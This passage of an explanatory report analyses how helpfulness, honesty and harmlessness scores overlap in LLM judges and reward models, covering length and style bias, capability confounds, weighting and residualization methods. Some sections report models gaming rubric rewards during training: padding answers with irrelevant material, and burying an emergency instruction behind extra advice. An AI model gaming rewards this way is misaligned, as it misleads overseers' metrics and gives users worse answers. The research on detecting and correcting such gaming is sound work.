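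## How much overlap comes from length, style and capability?

Rating helpfulness and honesty separately doesn't remove the overlap that comes from length, style or capability. Length and style vary even among responses from a single model. Capability varies mostly between models, so it explains little of the overlap when a developer compares responses from the same model.

### How one cue raises several scores

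Suppose a judge tends to give longer responses higher scores for both helpfulness and honesty. Part of the correlation between the two scores then comes from length. Its size is the product of each score's correlation with length:

correlation of the two scores = (correlation of helpfulness with length × correlation of honesty with length) + remainder.

If length correlates at 0.3 with both the helpfulness and honesty scores, it contributes 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) to the correlation between them, about a ninth of the 0.8 in the running example. Length would have to correlate at 0.89 with both scores to account for the full 0.8.

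In HelpSteer2's human ratings, length contributes almost nothing to the overlap between helpfulness and correctness, which correlate at 0.94. Helpfulness correlates at 0.06 with rated verbosity and at 0.08 with the number of characters. Given these correlations, length can correlate with correctness at 0.41 at most, so it contributes at most 0.03 to the 0.94.

Both correlations were higher in the first HelpSteer dataset, where the number of characters correlated at 0.20 with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues interpret the later drop as a sign that verbosity influenced annotators less. But the average response also grew from about 500 characters to about 1,500. When most responses are short, a longer one is more likely to contain something the user needed, so length can predict helpfulness even if annotators aren't biased toward longer responses.

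These correlations also pool all prompts. Hard questions might get long answers with low ratings, while the longer of two answers to the same question usually gets the higher rating. The two patterns could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even though raters prefer longer answers.

### Style and confident wording

A year before the factor analysis of Arena-Hard Auto described earlier, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared models using the same benchmark and five criteria. Most of the models were fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges.

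| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Most models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could hardly affect their ranking.

The correlation of 0.999 doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, since models that write well may be better in other ways too. Feuer and colleagues edited the answers of the top-scoring model and had a judge compare them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the facts, lowered it by 96%. The comparison is uneven because the sarcasm ran through whole answers while the factual edit changed a single claim in each. The researchers also reported only the overall score, so we can't tell whether sarcasm lowered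 the score for correctness.

Confident wording can directly affect how people rate factual accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed several models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

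Under UltraFeedback's guidelines, one overlooked error can distort three scores, because a rater who believes a confident but wrong answer would rate it highly for helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty.

Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, even though separate groups of people rated the two. If it correlated as strongly with both helpfulness and honesty scores, it would contribute 0.46 of the 0.8 correlation between them, more than half. But Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertive wording made answers seem better or good answers seemed more assertive. The link also varied by model. At the same level of quality, Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B.

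LLM judges can miss changes in confidence too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, mostly smaller and cheaper models, on scientific claims before and after small edits. Three people decided which edits made a claim go further than its evidence. The judges changed their verdict for 44.5% of the edits that extended a claim to a new domain, but for only 21% of those that removed a hedge. Harmless edits, such as a change of format, changed about 5.5% of verdicts.

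If a judge doesn't notice when "may be failing" becomes "is failing" in the car-battery answer, the honesty score loses one of the few things that should distinguish it from the helpfulness score. Cues that affect both scores, such as length and tone, then account for more of the honesty score.

### Does length still influence LLM judges?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 LLM judges in *Reliability without Validity* and reported a verbosity bias below 0.011 for every judge. This seems to conflict with the finding by Chen and colleagues (2026) that a predictor limited to surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in public datasets for testing judges.

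Both can be true because the audit examines the judges' verdicts, while Chen and colleagues examine the labels. A judge could ignore length even if the labels followed it, but it would then lose marks for disagreeing with them. A judge that favoured the same surface features as the labels would gain marks.

When comparing two responses, where guessing is right half the time, the surface predictor matched 67.4% of human votes in MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. It matched 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% in RM-Bench, whose designers varied the style of each answer. There is no comparable figure for the fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, because Chen and colleagues tested it only one response at a time. On that test, its chance-corrected agreement with the predictor was 0.07, the lowest of the five datasets, which is consistent with its weak correlation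 with length.

Labels that can be predicted from length aren't necessarily biased, since a longer answer may really be better. But developers can also create a link between length and labels when they build a dataset. RewardBench was designed to keep long answers from having an advantage, and the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of its pairs. A reward model that preferred short answers would therefore do better than chance.

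The audit's very low correlations are also puzzling. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders and correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. The highest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. If all pairs differed in length by about the same amount, GPT-4o-mini would pick the longer answer only about 50.5% of the time.

The judges agreed with people on about 83% of the pairs in which people had a preference, and the surface predictor matched people's votes 67.4% of the time. If the judges' disagreements with people were unrelated to surface form, the judges would match the predictor about 61% of the time. The predictor may rely mostly on features other than length.

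Alternatively, the audit's calculation may have hidden the effect. The audit defines the length difference as answer A's length minus answer B's, but doesn't specify whether A is always the same answer or whichever one the judge saw first. If the researchers kept the lengths in a fixed order but recorded the verdicts by position, showing each pair in both orders would push the correlation toward zero.

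Padding experiments, which add length without useful content, show larger effects. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges that the audit also covered. In both columns below, a positive number means the judge preferred longer answers, but the columns use different scales.

| Judge | Audit, MT-Bench answers | Padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | 0.40 |
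| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Of the five judges in the audit, Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest value, but it slightly preferred the shorter answer in the padding experiment. When the extra length contained useful material, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also used padding and reports a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small judge, and about 0.13 for MiniMax's stronger models.

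Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias on one dataset with one set of instructions, and they suppressed the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering. They don't claim that the bias has disappeared. Stronger judges seem less sensitive to padding, but some capable ones still favour it. These experiments also record one verdict per pair, so they can't show how much length adds to the overlap between helpfulness and honesty. To measure that, a developer has to correlate length with each score, preferably among responses to the same prompt.

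### Capability and the meaning of honesty

More capable models tend to do better on many tests at once, including some that are supposed to measure safety or honesty. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and standardized each benchmark.
2. They found the weighted sum of these scores with the largest variance, the same calculation that gives the first eigenvalue in the running example. This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and its value for each model became that model's capability score.
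3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, after reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, correlated at 0.82 with capability. Safety scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for harmful and power-seeking choices in text-based games, correlated at −0.50 with capability, so more capable models tended to behave worse. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average.

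Measures related to honesty varied just as widely in their correlation with capability. MT-Bench, used here as a rough measure of helpfulness, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. Multiplying 0.79 by an honesty measure's correlation with capability gives the correlation between that measure and helpfulness that capability alone would produce across models.

| Honesty measure | Correlation with capability | Implied correlation with helpfulness |
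|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (calibration error) | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −0.67 | −0.53 |

The last column is approximate because most of these are rank correlations, and the calibration figure uses accuracy on a general knowledge test instead of the capability score. Even so, capability could raise honesty and helpfulness scores together, move them in opposite directions or create little relationship between them, depending on how the developer measures honesty.

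As with the car-battery answers, adding two scores that both rise with capability isn't double counting if the developer values both results. But a test such as TruthfulQA may measure little besides knowledge, which a helpfulness score usually rewards already.

Scores from LLM judges can also follow capability instead of the quality they are supposed to measure. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a score for scenario realism varied strongly with the size of the model being tested but didn't distinguish safe models from versions with their safety training removed.

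### What newer factor analyses have found

A general capability factor still appears in recent data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the general factor in a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac explained 65.6%.

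The factor may have weakened since developers began training models specifically to reason. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component of scores on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The later group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Krakauer also warns that mixing older and newer models inflates correlations, because the newer ones do better on everything.

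Safety benchmarks are harder to summarize with one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight such benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. The three factors were truthfulness, strictness in refusing requests, and handling of harm that depends on context. Truthfulness and strictness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

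In the same data, models that did better on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of answering harmless requests that only look dangerous (correlations of −0.67 and −0.77), though most developers want both abilities. Adding two standardized scores that correlate at −0.7 would give a total with a variance of 0.6, compared with 2 for uncorrelated scores, so models that differ greatly in how readily they refuse would end up with similar totals.

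*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), by contrast, found that the 37 behaviours it tested, including honesty and resistance to manipulation, did form a general factor. The tests differ, and a set without a strong conflict like the one over refusals is more likely to produce such a factor. If one LLM judge scored all the behaviours, that judge's halo effect could also contribute.

Newer work still finds a general capability factor but gives less reason to assume that honesty is part of it. *Pressure Reveals Character* cites MASK, a newer honesty benchmark on which honesty didn't correlate with general capability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no capability benchmarks, so their truthfulness factor could partly reflect knowledge.

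### Opposite correlations between and within models

All the correlations in these factor analyses are calculated across models. A measure can work well for comparing versions of one model but mislead a developer who is comparing different models. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

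Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better), so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. If a developer adjusts one model's confidence without changing its answers, accuracy stays the same, so the Brier score does show whether calibration improved.

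Correlations between criteria can even change sign. Here are nine invented responses to the same question, three from each of three models.

| Model | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Helpfulness 1, honesty 2 | Helpfulness 2, honesty 3 | Helpfulness 3, honesty 1 |
| Medium | Helpfulness 3, honesty 4 | Helpfulness 4, honesty 5 | Helpfulness 5, honesty 3 |
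| Strong | Helpfulness 5, honesty 6 | Helpfulness 6, honesty 7 | Helpfulness 7, honesty 5 |

The three models average 2, 4 and 6 on both helpfulness and honesty, so their averages correlate perfectly. Among each model's responses, though, the most helpful is the least honest, perhaps because it gives a definite answer that the evidence doesn't support.

The overall covariance is the covariance of the model averages plus the average covariance within models:

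8/3 + (−1/3) = 7/3.

The overall variance of each criterion is 8/3 + 2/3 = 10/3. Across all nine responses, helpfulness and honesty therefore correlate at 0.7. Within any one model, they correlate at (−1/3) / (2/3) = −0.5.

Now suppose the developer adds harmlessness, which is unrelated to either helpfulness or honesty, and wants it to account for a third of the composite's variance. Helpfulness and honesty each keep a weight of 1. The developer standardizes the scores within whichever set of responses they are comparing.

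| Weight on harmlessness | Its effective weight across all models | Its effective weight within one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no correction | 23% | 50% |
| 1.30, chosen using all models | 33% | 63% |
| 0.71, chosen within one model | 13% | 33% |

With equal weights, harmlessness has too little influence across models and too much within each model. A correction based on all nine responses raises its weight and worsens the imbalance within each model, while one based on a single model lowers its weight and worsens the imbalance across models.

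Subtracting the predicted overlap fails in the same way. Across all responses, each extra point of helpfulness predicts 0.7 more points of honesty, so the developer might subtract 0.7 × helpfulness from every honesty score. Within each model, the adjusted honesty score correlates at −0.81 with helpfulness, compared with −0.5 before. If two responses from the same model were equally honest, the more helpful one would get a lower adjusted honesty score.

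The right correlation depends on which responses the composite will compare. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, so differences in capability affect which response scores higher. In reinforcement learning, a developer often compares several responses from one model to the same prompt. A correlation estimated from UltraFeedback could have the wrong size, or even the wrong sign, for that use.

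Feuer and colleagues found a similar reversal between stages of training. They measured honesty by world knowledge, helpfulness by instruction-following and harmlessness by safety tests. In the first stage, models trained on more data did better on all three. When three of the models were trained further on preferences from UltraFeedback, world knowledge fell by 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8 points, while safety rose by 0.4, 5.0 and 0.6. Instruction-following improved in two models and got worse in the third, though many of the gains were not statistically significant. Someone relying on the correlation from the first stage would have wrongly expected knowledge and safety to keep rising together. However, these results compare versions of a model rather than responses from the same model.

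## Should overlapping criteria be merged or grouped?

The simplest correction for overlap is to group criteria that measure the same thing, average the scores within each group, and then weight the groups. In the running example, helpfulness and honesty form one group and harmlessness stands alone. The average of two standardized scores that correlate at 0.8 has a variance of (1 + 1 + 1.6)/4 = 0.9, so the developer standardizes it again by dividing by √0.9, or about 0.95. If the merged score and harmlessness then get equal weight, the effective weight of harmlessness, meaning its share of the variance, rises from 24% to 50%.

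This change comes from the weight the developer puts on the group, not from the averaging. Averaging helpfulness and honesty and then doubling the result gives the original sum, so harmlessness stays at 24%. The table shows the totals for the two invented responses, F (detailed but slightly reckless) and G (ordinary but careful), under three group weights, with the weight of harmlessness fixed at 1.

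| Weight of the merged score | Multiplier on helpfulness and on honesty | Effective weight of harmlessness | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.53 | 50% | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| 1.47 | 0.77 | 33% | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 1.90 (the original sum) | 1.00 | 24% | 1.50 | 1.20 |

The first row treats helpfulness and honesty as one concern, equal in importance to harmlessness. The second row keeps all three as separate concerns, each with a third of the variance. The correlation is 0.8 in every row, so the developer can't use it to decide which row to choose.

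Merging also leaves honesty without a weight of its own. In the first row, a response that is one standard deviation more honest and no more helpful gains 0.53 points instead of 1, so a response needs 1.9 standard deviations more honesty to offset being one standard deviation less harmless. This is a loss if the developer values honesty apart from helpfulness. If only the definitions overlap, the developer can keep both criteria and assign the shared item to one of them, by scoring accuracy under helpfulness and openness about uncertainty under honesty.

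### Weights at two levels

Grouping is more useful with long lists of criteria. According to the OECD handbook, if every indicator has the same weight, groups with more indicators weigh more in the total. For example, the benchmark in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) has 129 criteria in 12 categories, including 36 criteria for formatting and 3 for accuracy. Equal weights would give formatting 28% of the total and accuracy 2%.

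Their finance experts set the category weights first, at 9.5% for formatting and 19% for accuracy. Each category then divides its weight among its criteria:

weight of a criterion = category weight × its importance / total importance of the criteria in its category.

Each criterion has an importance of 12, 5, 2 or 1. The three accuracy criteria share 19% of the total weight. Correct final calculations have an importance of 12 and the other two accuracy criteria have 5 each, so correct calculations get 19% × 12/22, or 10.4% of the total. Adding a thirty-seventh formatting criterion would reduce only the weights of the other formatting criteria.

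This protects against duplicates within a category but not across categories. If a structure criterion and a formatting criterion both penalize the same untidy sheet, the untidiness still counts twice.

### Choosing the groups

Grouping by meaning puts together criteria whose definitions cover the same thing. The groups don't depend on a particular sample of responses, but criteria with similar names can measure different behaviour. An honesty group might include a test of common misconceptions and a test of sycophancy, although in Ren and colleagues' data more capable models did better on the first and worse on the second. Averaging the two scores would cancel much of what each test measures.

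Using a language model to merge overlapping criteria can reduce accuracy. When Fu and colleagues had a model combine similar items from their five-role checklists, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points on RewardBench 2 and by 8 to 14.6 points on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. They suggest that a criterion repeated across roles may be more important. However, the same model played all five roles, so the repetition is weak evidence of importance. Fu and colleagues also prompted the model to remove conflicting criteria during merging, which may have caused part of the loss.

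Grouping criteria by how strongly their scores correlate can merge two different things when few responses distinguish them. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 responses as pass or fail on helpfulness and honesty. 880 pass both, 100 misunderstand the question, make false claims and fail both, and 20 are helpful but invent a source, so they fail only honesty. The two criteria correlate at 0.90, and a developer looking only at the correlation would merge them. But a separate honesty criterion is needed to identify those 20 responses. In another set of 1,000 responses, to prompts that ask for sources, 200 might fail only honesty, 700 pass both and 100 fail both, and the correlation would be 0.51.

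In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they selected revised criteria by how the scores behaved. The selected criteria separated good from bad responses better and gave more consistent results across judges, but 17.84% were invalid for the task. Checking what the criteria meant first removed the invalid ones and kept part of the improvement. Average accuracy in choosing the better response was 49.9% with both steps and 49.0% with score behaviour alone, so the check on meaning did not lower accuracy.

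Some researchers group criteria by correlation first and consider meaning second. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) used five separate runs of GPT-4o to propose criteria for rating what surgeons say to trainees during operations. GPT-4o scored 4,210 remarks on all the proposed criteria, a clustering program grouped the criteria by correlation, and GPT-4o wrote one definition for each group. The six resulting criteria, which include clarity, urgency and encouragement, had an average absolute correlation of only 0.26.

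The merged list was slightly better than the original five lists at predicting whether a trainee changed what they were doing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.74, compared with an average of 0.70 for the five lists and 0.73 for the best of them. But a model told to write one definition for a group will write one even if the group contains two different ideas. In the invented-source example, it would probably define a generally good answer. It is safer to use correlations to find candidates, decide by meaning which ones may share a group, and check the result on prompts where their ratings should differ.

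### A rising total with falling parts

An unbalanced list of criteria can do more damage in training than in a ranking of existing responses, because the model learns which criteria earn the most points. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using rubrics (weighted checklists written for each prompt). GPT-4.1 mini judged whether a response met each item. For the chat prompts, the researchers sorted the items into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety.

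The total rubric score kept rising during training, but the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2.0, a newer version of the chat benchmark described earlier, rose and then fell. Communication style stopped improving. After Xia and colleagues statistically removed the overlap between the dimensions, both style and factual reliability clearly declined. In the training samples, they saw the model listing irrelevant or redundant material, which satisfied more rubric items but made the answers worse. They call this pattern intra-rubric reward divergence.

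Even the dimension scores did not show all of the decline. Conciseness items made up a third of the weight of communication style, and their scores fell steadily while the dimension's score stayed flat. A group chosen by meaning can therefore hide a falling criterion, just as the total hides a falling group.

Xia and colleagues trace the problem to the unequal sizes of the dimensions. If W_d is the combined weight of the items in dimension d and r_d is the weighted share of them that a response meets, the rubric score is

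r = Σ (W_d / total weight) × r_d.

A dimension with many heavily weighted items dominates the reward. The dimensions whose scores rose in training had much more weight than those whose scores stagnated or fell.

### Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation

Their correction, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), compares several responses to the same prompt separately on each dimension. In their experiments there were eight responses per prompt. The calculation has three steps:

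1. Standardize response i's score on each dimension within the set: z_{i,d} = (r_{i,d} − μ_d) / (σ_d + ε), where μ_d and σ_d are the mean and standard deviation over the responses, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
2. Average the z-scores with equal weights over the dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers, which gives R_i.
3. Standardize R_i over the responses in the same way. The result tells the training algorithm how strongly to encourage or discourage each response.

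Suppose a rubric has eight items on instructions and two on style, all with equal weight, and the model writes three responses.

| Response | Instructions met (of 8) | Style items met (of 2) | Rubric score | FRDA average (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Y | 5 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Z | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.84 |

X ranks higher under the rubric score, and Y ranks higher under FRDA. Whether the change in ranking is an improvement depends on whether two style items should matter as much as eight instructions, which is again a value judgment.

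Xia and colleagues averaged the benchmark scores over steps 400 to 600 of training, when this kind of decline usually appears. They also tested rubric dropout, an existing method that randomly leaves out some items during training.

| Benchmark | Plain rubric score | FRDA | Gain from FRDA | Best gain from dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 67.41 | 72.46 | 5.05 | 2.13 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.56 | 83.16 | 3.60 | 2.21 |
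| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.71 | 49.70 | 8.99 | 4.24 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.76 | 55.68 | 1.92 | 1.78 |

The gain was smallest in medicine, where the weights were already the most balanced. This fits the explanation, but it is only suggestive because there were three domains and the benchmarks differed. The total rubric score rose about as fast with FRDA as without it, so slower training doesn't explain the gains. At step 600 on Arena-Hard, the responses were also 13% shorter.

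Standardizing the scores was essential. When Xia and colleagues gave the dimensions equal weights but averaged their raw scores, the result on Arena-Hard was 2.65 points worse than with the plain rubric score. They attribute this to dimensions with widely spread scores dominating the average.

But standardizing discards the size of a difference. If seven of eight responses meet every safety item, the eighth gets a safety score of about −2.6, whether it missed one minor item or all of them. Standardizing can also magnify a judge's errors. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) rescaled each criterion so that meeting it raised the judge's average score by the same amount. Even with correct labels to guide the rescaling, the share of response sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This was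 partly because, when meeting a criterion had raised the score only slightly, rescaling also enlarged the noise in that criterion. FRDA rescales whole dimensions, which should be less noisy, but a dimension with one or two items has much the same problem.

FRDA corrects for the number of items in each dimension but doesn't remove correlation between dimensions. If helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness were the three dimensions, FRDA would standardize each and add them equally, as the running example already does, so harmlessness would stay at 24% for responses with those correlations. Xia and colleagues have a separate method for overlap between dimensions, based on subtraction.

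Grouping may matter less when nobody trains a model on the composite. Qian and colleagues kept the rubric criteria and the judgments fixed and changed only how they combined them. With a flat weighted sum, they identified the better response in 73.2% of pairs using one judge and 73.0% using another, compared with 72.6% and 71.3% with a grouped sum. One possible reason their results differ from Xia and colleagues' is that existing responses weren't produced to exploit the weights.

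### A rare failure of honesty

The main objection to merging is that a merged score can hide a rare but serious failure. A response that is one standard deviation above the mean in helpfulness and one below it in honesty gets an average merged score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, honesty falls at least two standard deviations behind helpfulness in only about 8 of 10,000 responses, so a developer could easily miss the problem in testing. Adding the scores separately also lets helpfulness make up for dishonesty, but merging them halves the penalty for dishonesty relative to harmlessness.

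One reply is to report the component scores next to the total. The OECD handbook does this for a technology index on which Finland scores 74 and Japan 70. Finland has 19 for patents and 100 for telephones, while Japan has 100 for patents and 21 for internet use. Someone choosing between two models could use such a table to spot a low honesty score. The table wouldn't change what a model learns, though, because training uses only the total. The developer would have to notice a decline in honesty and intervene.

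Another reply is to set a minimum score for honesty instead of giving it a weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which describes training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria, at least partly supports this. The model's score on the type of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It had learned to earn points for extra advice while missing or burying the important decision. In one emergency, the instruction to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

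Changing the weights didn't help (25.3). When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met, the physicians' score recovered to 34.9. Rewriting each group as one description, with a condition that cancels its credit, raised it to 36.8. Both scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1. Allowing partial credit for each group worked about as well (36.3), as did having the judge give one score for the whole list (36.7). The evidence against scoring each criterion separately is stronger than the evidence for all-or-nothing credit.

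Strict rules also need an accurate judge. If a response must pass ten criteria, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each one, the judge will reject a faultless response about 40% of the time. Poeltl and colleagues require every final calculation to be correct, which a program can check, but allow a limited number of violations on the criteria that an AI judge assesses. A minimum can also leave a model with little to learn from. When the medical researchers combined all the criteria into a single pass-or-fail group, all the responses within a set received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets.

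A developer could set a minimum honesty rating that rejects only the worst responses. On UltraFeedback's scale, a 1 means "Confident but entirely wrong", so a rule could reject any response rated 1, however helpful it seems. The rule should use the original scale, because a cutoff in standard deviations would move whenever the set of responses changed. The developer would still have to decide whether to give honesty its own weight when comparing the responses that pass.

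## What happens when the shared part is subtracted?

A developer can keep separate helpfulness and honesty scores and subtract the overlap from one of them, which is called residualization. The developer fits a straight line that predicts one score from the other, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score and keeps the remainder. If two standardized scores x and y correlate at ρ, the line predicts ρx for y, so the remainder is y − ρx. This remainder is uncorrelated with x and has a variance of 1 − ρ².

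A developer can use subtraction to remove something nobody values, such as padding, or to remove one valued criterion from another, such as helpfulness from honesty. The calculation is the same in both cases, but removing a valued criterion can have perverse effects.

### Subtracting verbosity

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 separate scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network sets the weights for adding them based on the prompt, so safety can count for more when a prompt invites a harmful answer. Most of the scores correlated strongly with verbosity. Since none of the weights could be negative, the total would also have favoured long answers.

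The researchers therefore replaced each score r with r − λv, where v is the verbosity score, and chose λ for each r so that the result was uncorrelated with v. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λ follows from setting the covariance to zero:

Cov(r − λv, v) = Cov(r, v) − λVar(v) = 0

λ = Cov(r, v) / Var(v) = ρ × (standard deviation of r / standard deviation of v).

λ is the slope of the regression line of the score on verbosity, so the corrected score is the residual plus a constant. If a score has a standard deviation of 1.2 and correlates at 0.3 with a verbosity score whose standard deviation is 0.8, λ is 0.45. The correction then subtracts 0.45 points for each point of verbosity.

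ArmoRM's developers instead used Spearman's rank correlation, calculated on UltraFeedback. There is no such formula for λ with rank correlation, because changing λ can reorder the responses, so a program has to search for the right value. If every corrected score has a Pearson correlation of zero with verbosity, so does any sum of those scores with fixed weights. This may not hold for rank correlations, or for weights that change with the prompt, as ArmoRM's do.

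ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the conventional reward model it was built from. The two models differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the verbosity correction contributed.

Subtracting length would hardly change the running example. If length correlates at 0.3 with both helpfulness and honesty and is unrelated to harmlessness, subtracting it lowers the correlation between helpfulness and honesty from 0.8 to (0.8 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09) = 0.78. The effective weight of harmlessness is still 24%.

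### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built the separation into the training of the reward model. Their model has two outputs, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L), and the sum of the two has to predict which response people preferred. Training also minimizes

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length.

The lowest possible value is −1, which requires Q to be uncorrelated with length and L to be perfectly correlated with it. Another penalty pushes the two outputs to rely on different features of the response. The developer then discards L and uses only Q to score responses during reinforcement learning.

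On a test set of human preferences, the correction reduced Kendall's τ between reward and length from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the corrected model still favoured longer responses within pairs. It agreed with people on 82.4% of the pairs in which they preferred the longer response and 45.4% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs, so the model picked it in about 73%, compared with 78% before the correction. The correlation probably didn't show this preference because it pooled responses to different prompts.

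Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar problem when they re-tested the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024). This method estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it, without assuming that reward changes linearly with length. On AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But when responses to the same prompt were compared, four of the five models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of these the new correlation was stronger than the original.

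### When a longer answer says more

The main objection to subtracting length is that a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more useful information. If a response about a flat car battery includes one more useful check, the correction penalizes it as if the extra text were padding. Suppose a helpfulness score is perfectly accurate and correlates with length only because longer answers contain more useful material. Subtracting length then lowers the score's correlation with true helpfulness from 1 to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between helpfulness and length. This is 0.95 when ρ is 0.3 and 0.80 when ρ is 0.6.

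One response to the objection is to let the correction depend on the prompt. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) keeps ODIN's two outputs and adds a third, which uses the prompt to set how much of the length output to add back. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old may call for a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy may not. Bu, Huo and colleagues tested this on WebGPT's human comparisons, which they grouped by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. "Length-sensitive" pairs seem to be those in which people preferred the longer response.

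| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length added back by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

ODIN lost more than four points of accuracy after length was removed, and adding length back recovered them. But we can't tell from accuracy on human labels whether the recovered part was legitimate, since the labels may share the bias toward long answers.

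Other methods try to describe the effect of length more accurately. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve instead of a straight line. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier to guess which of two responses is longer from the reward model's internal representation, then trains the reward model to make the classifier fail. This can also remove relationships that a correlation misses. A language model trained with this reward model averaged 66.2 on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.9 for Bu and colleagues' method and 61.4 for a plain length penalty. However, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468.

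None of these methods directly separates padding from useful content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to do so by varying length and content separately. When a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B, they generate versions of the responses with the same content but different lengths and check whether the preference reverses. If it reverses in more than half of the comparisons, they retrain the reward model to prefer B to a version of A cut to B's length. They also write versions of A of the same length but with worse content, for example with details removed, and train the model to prefer the original.

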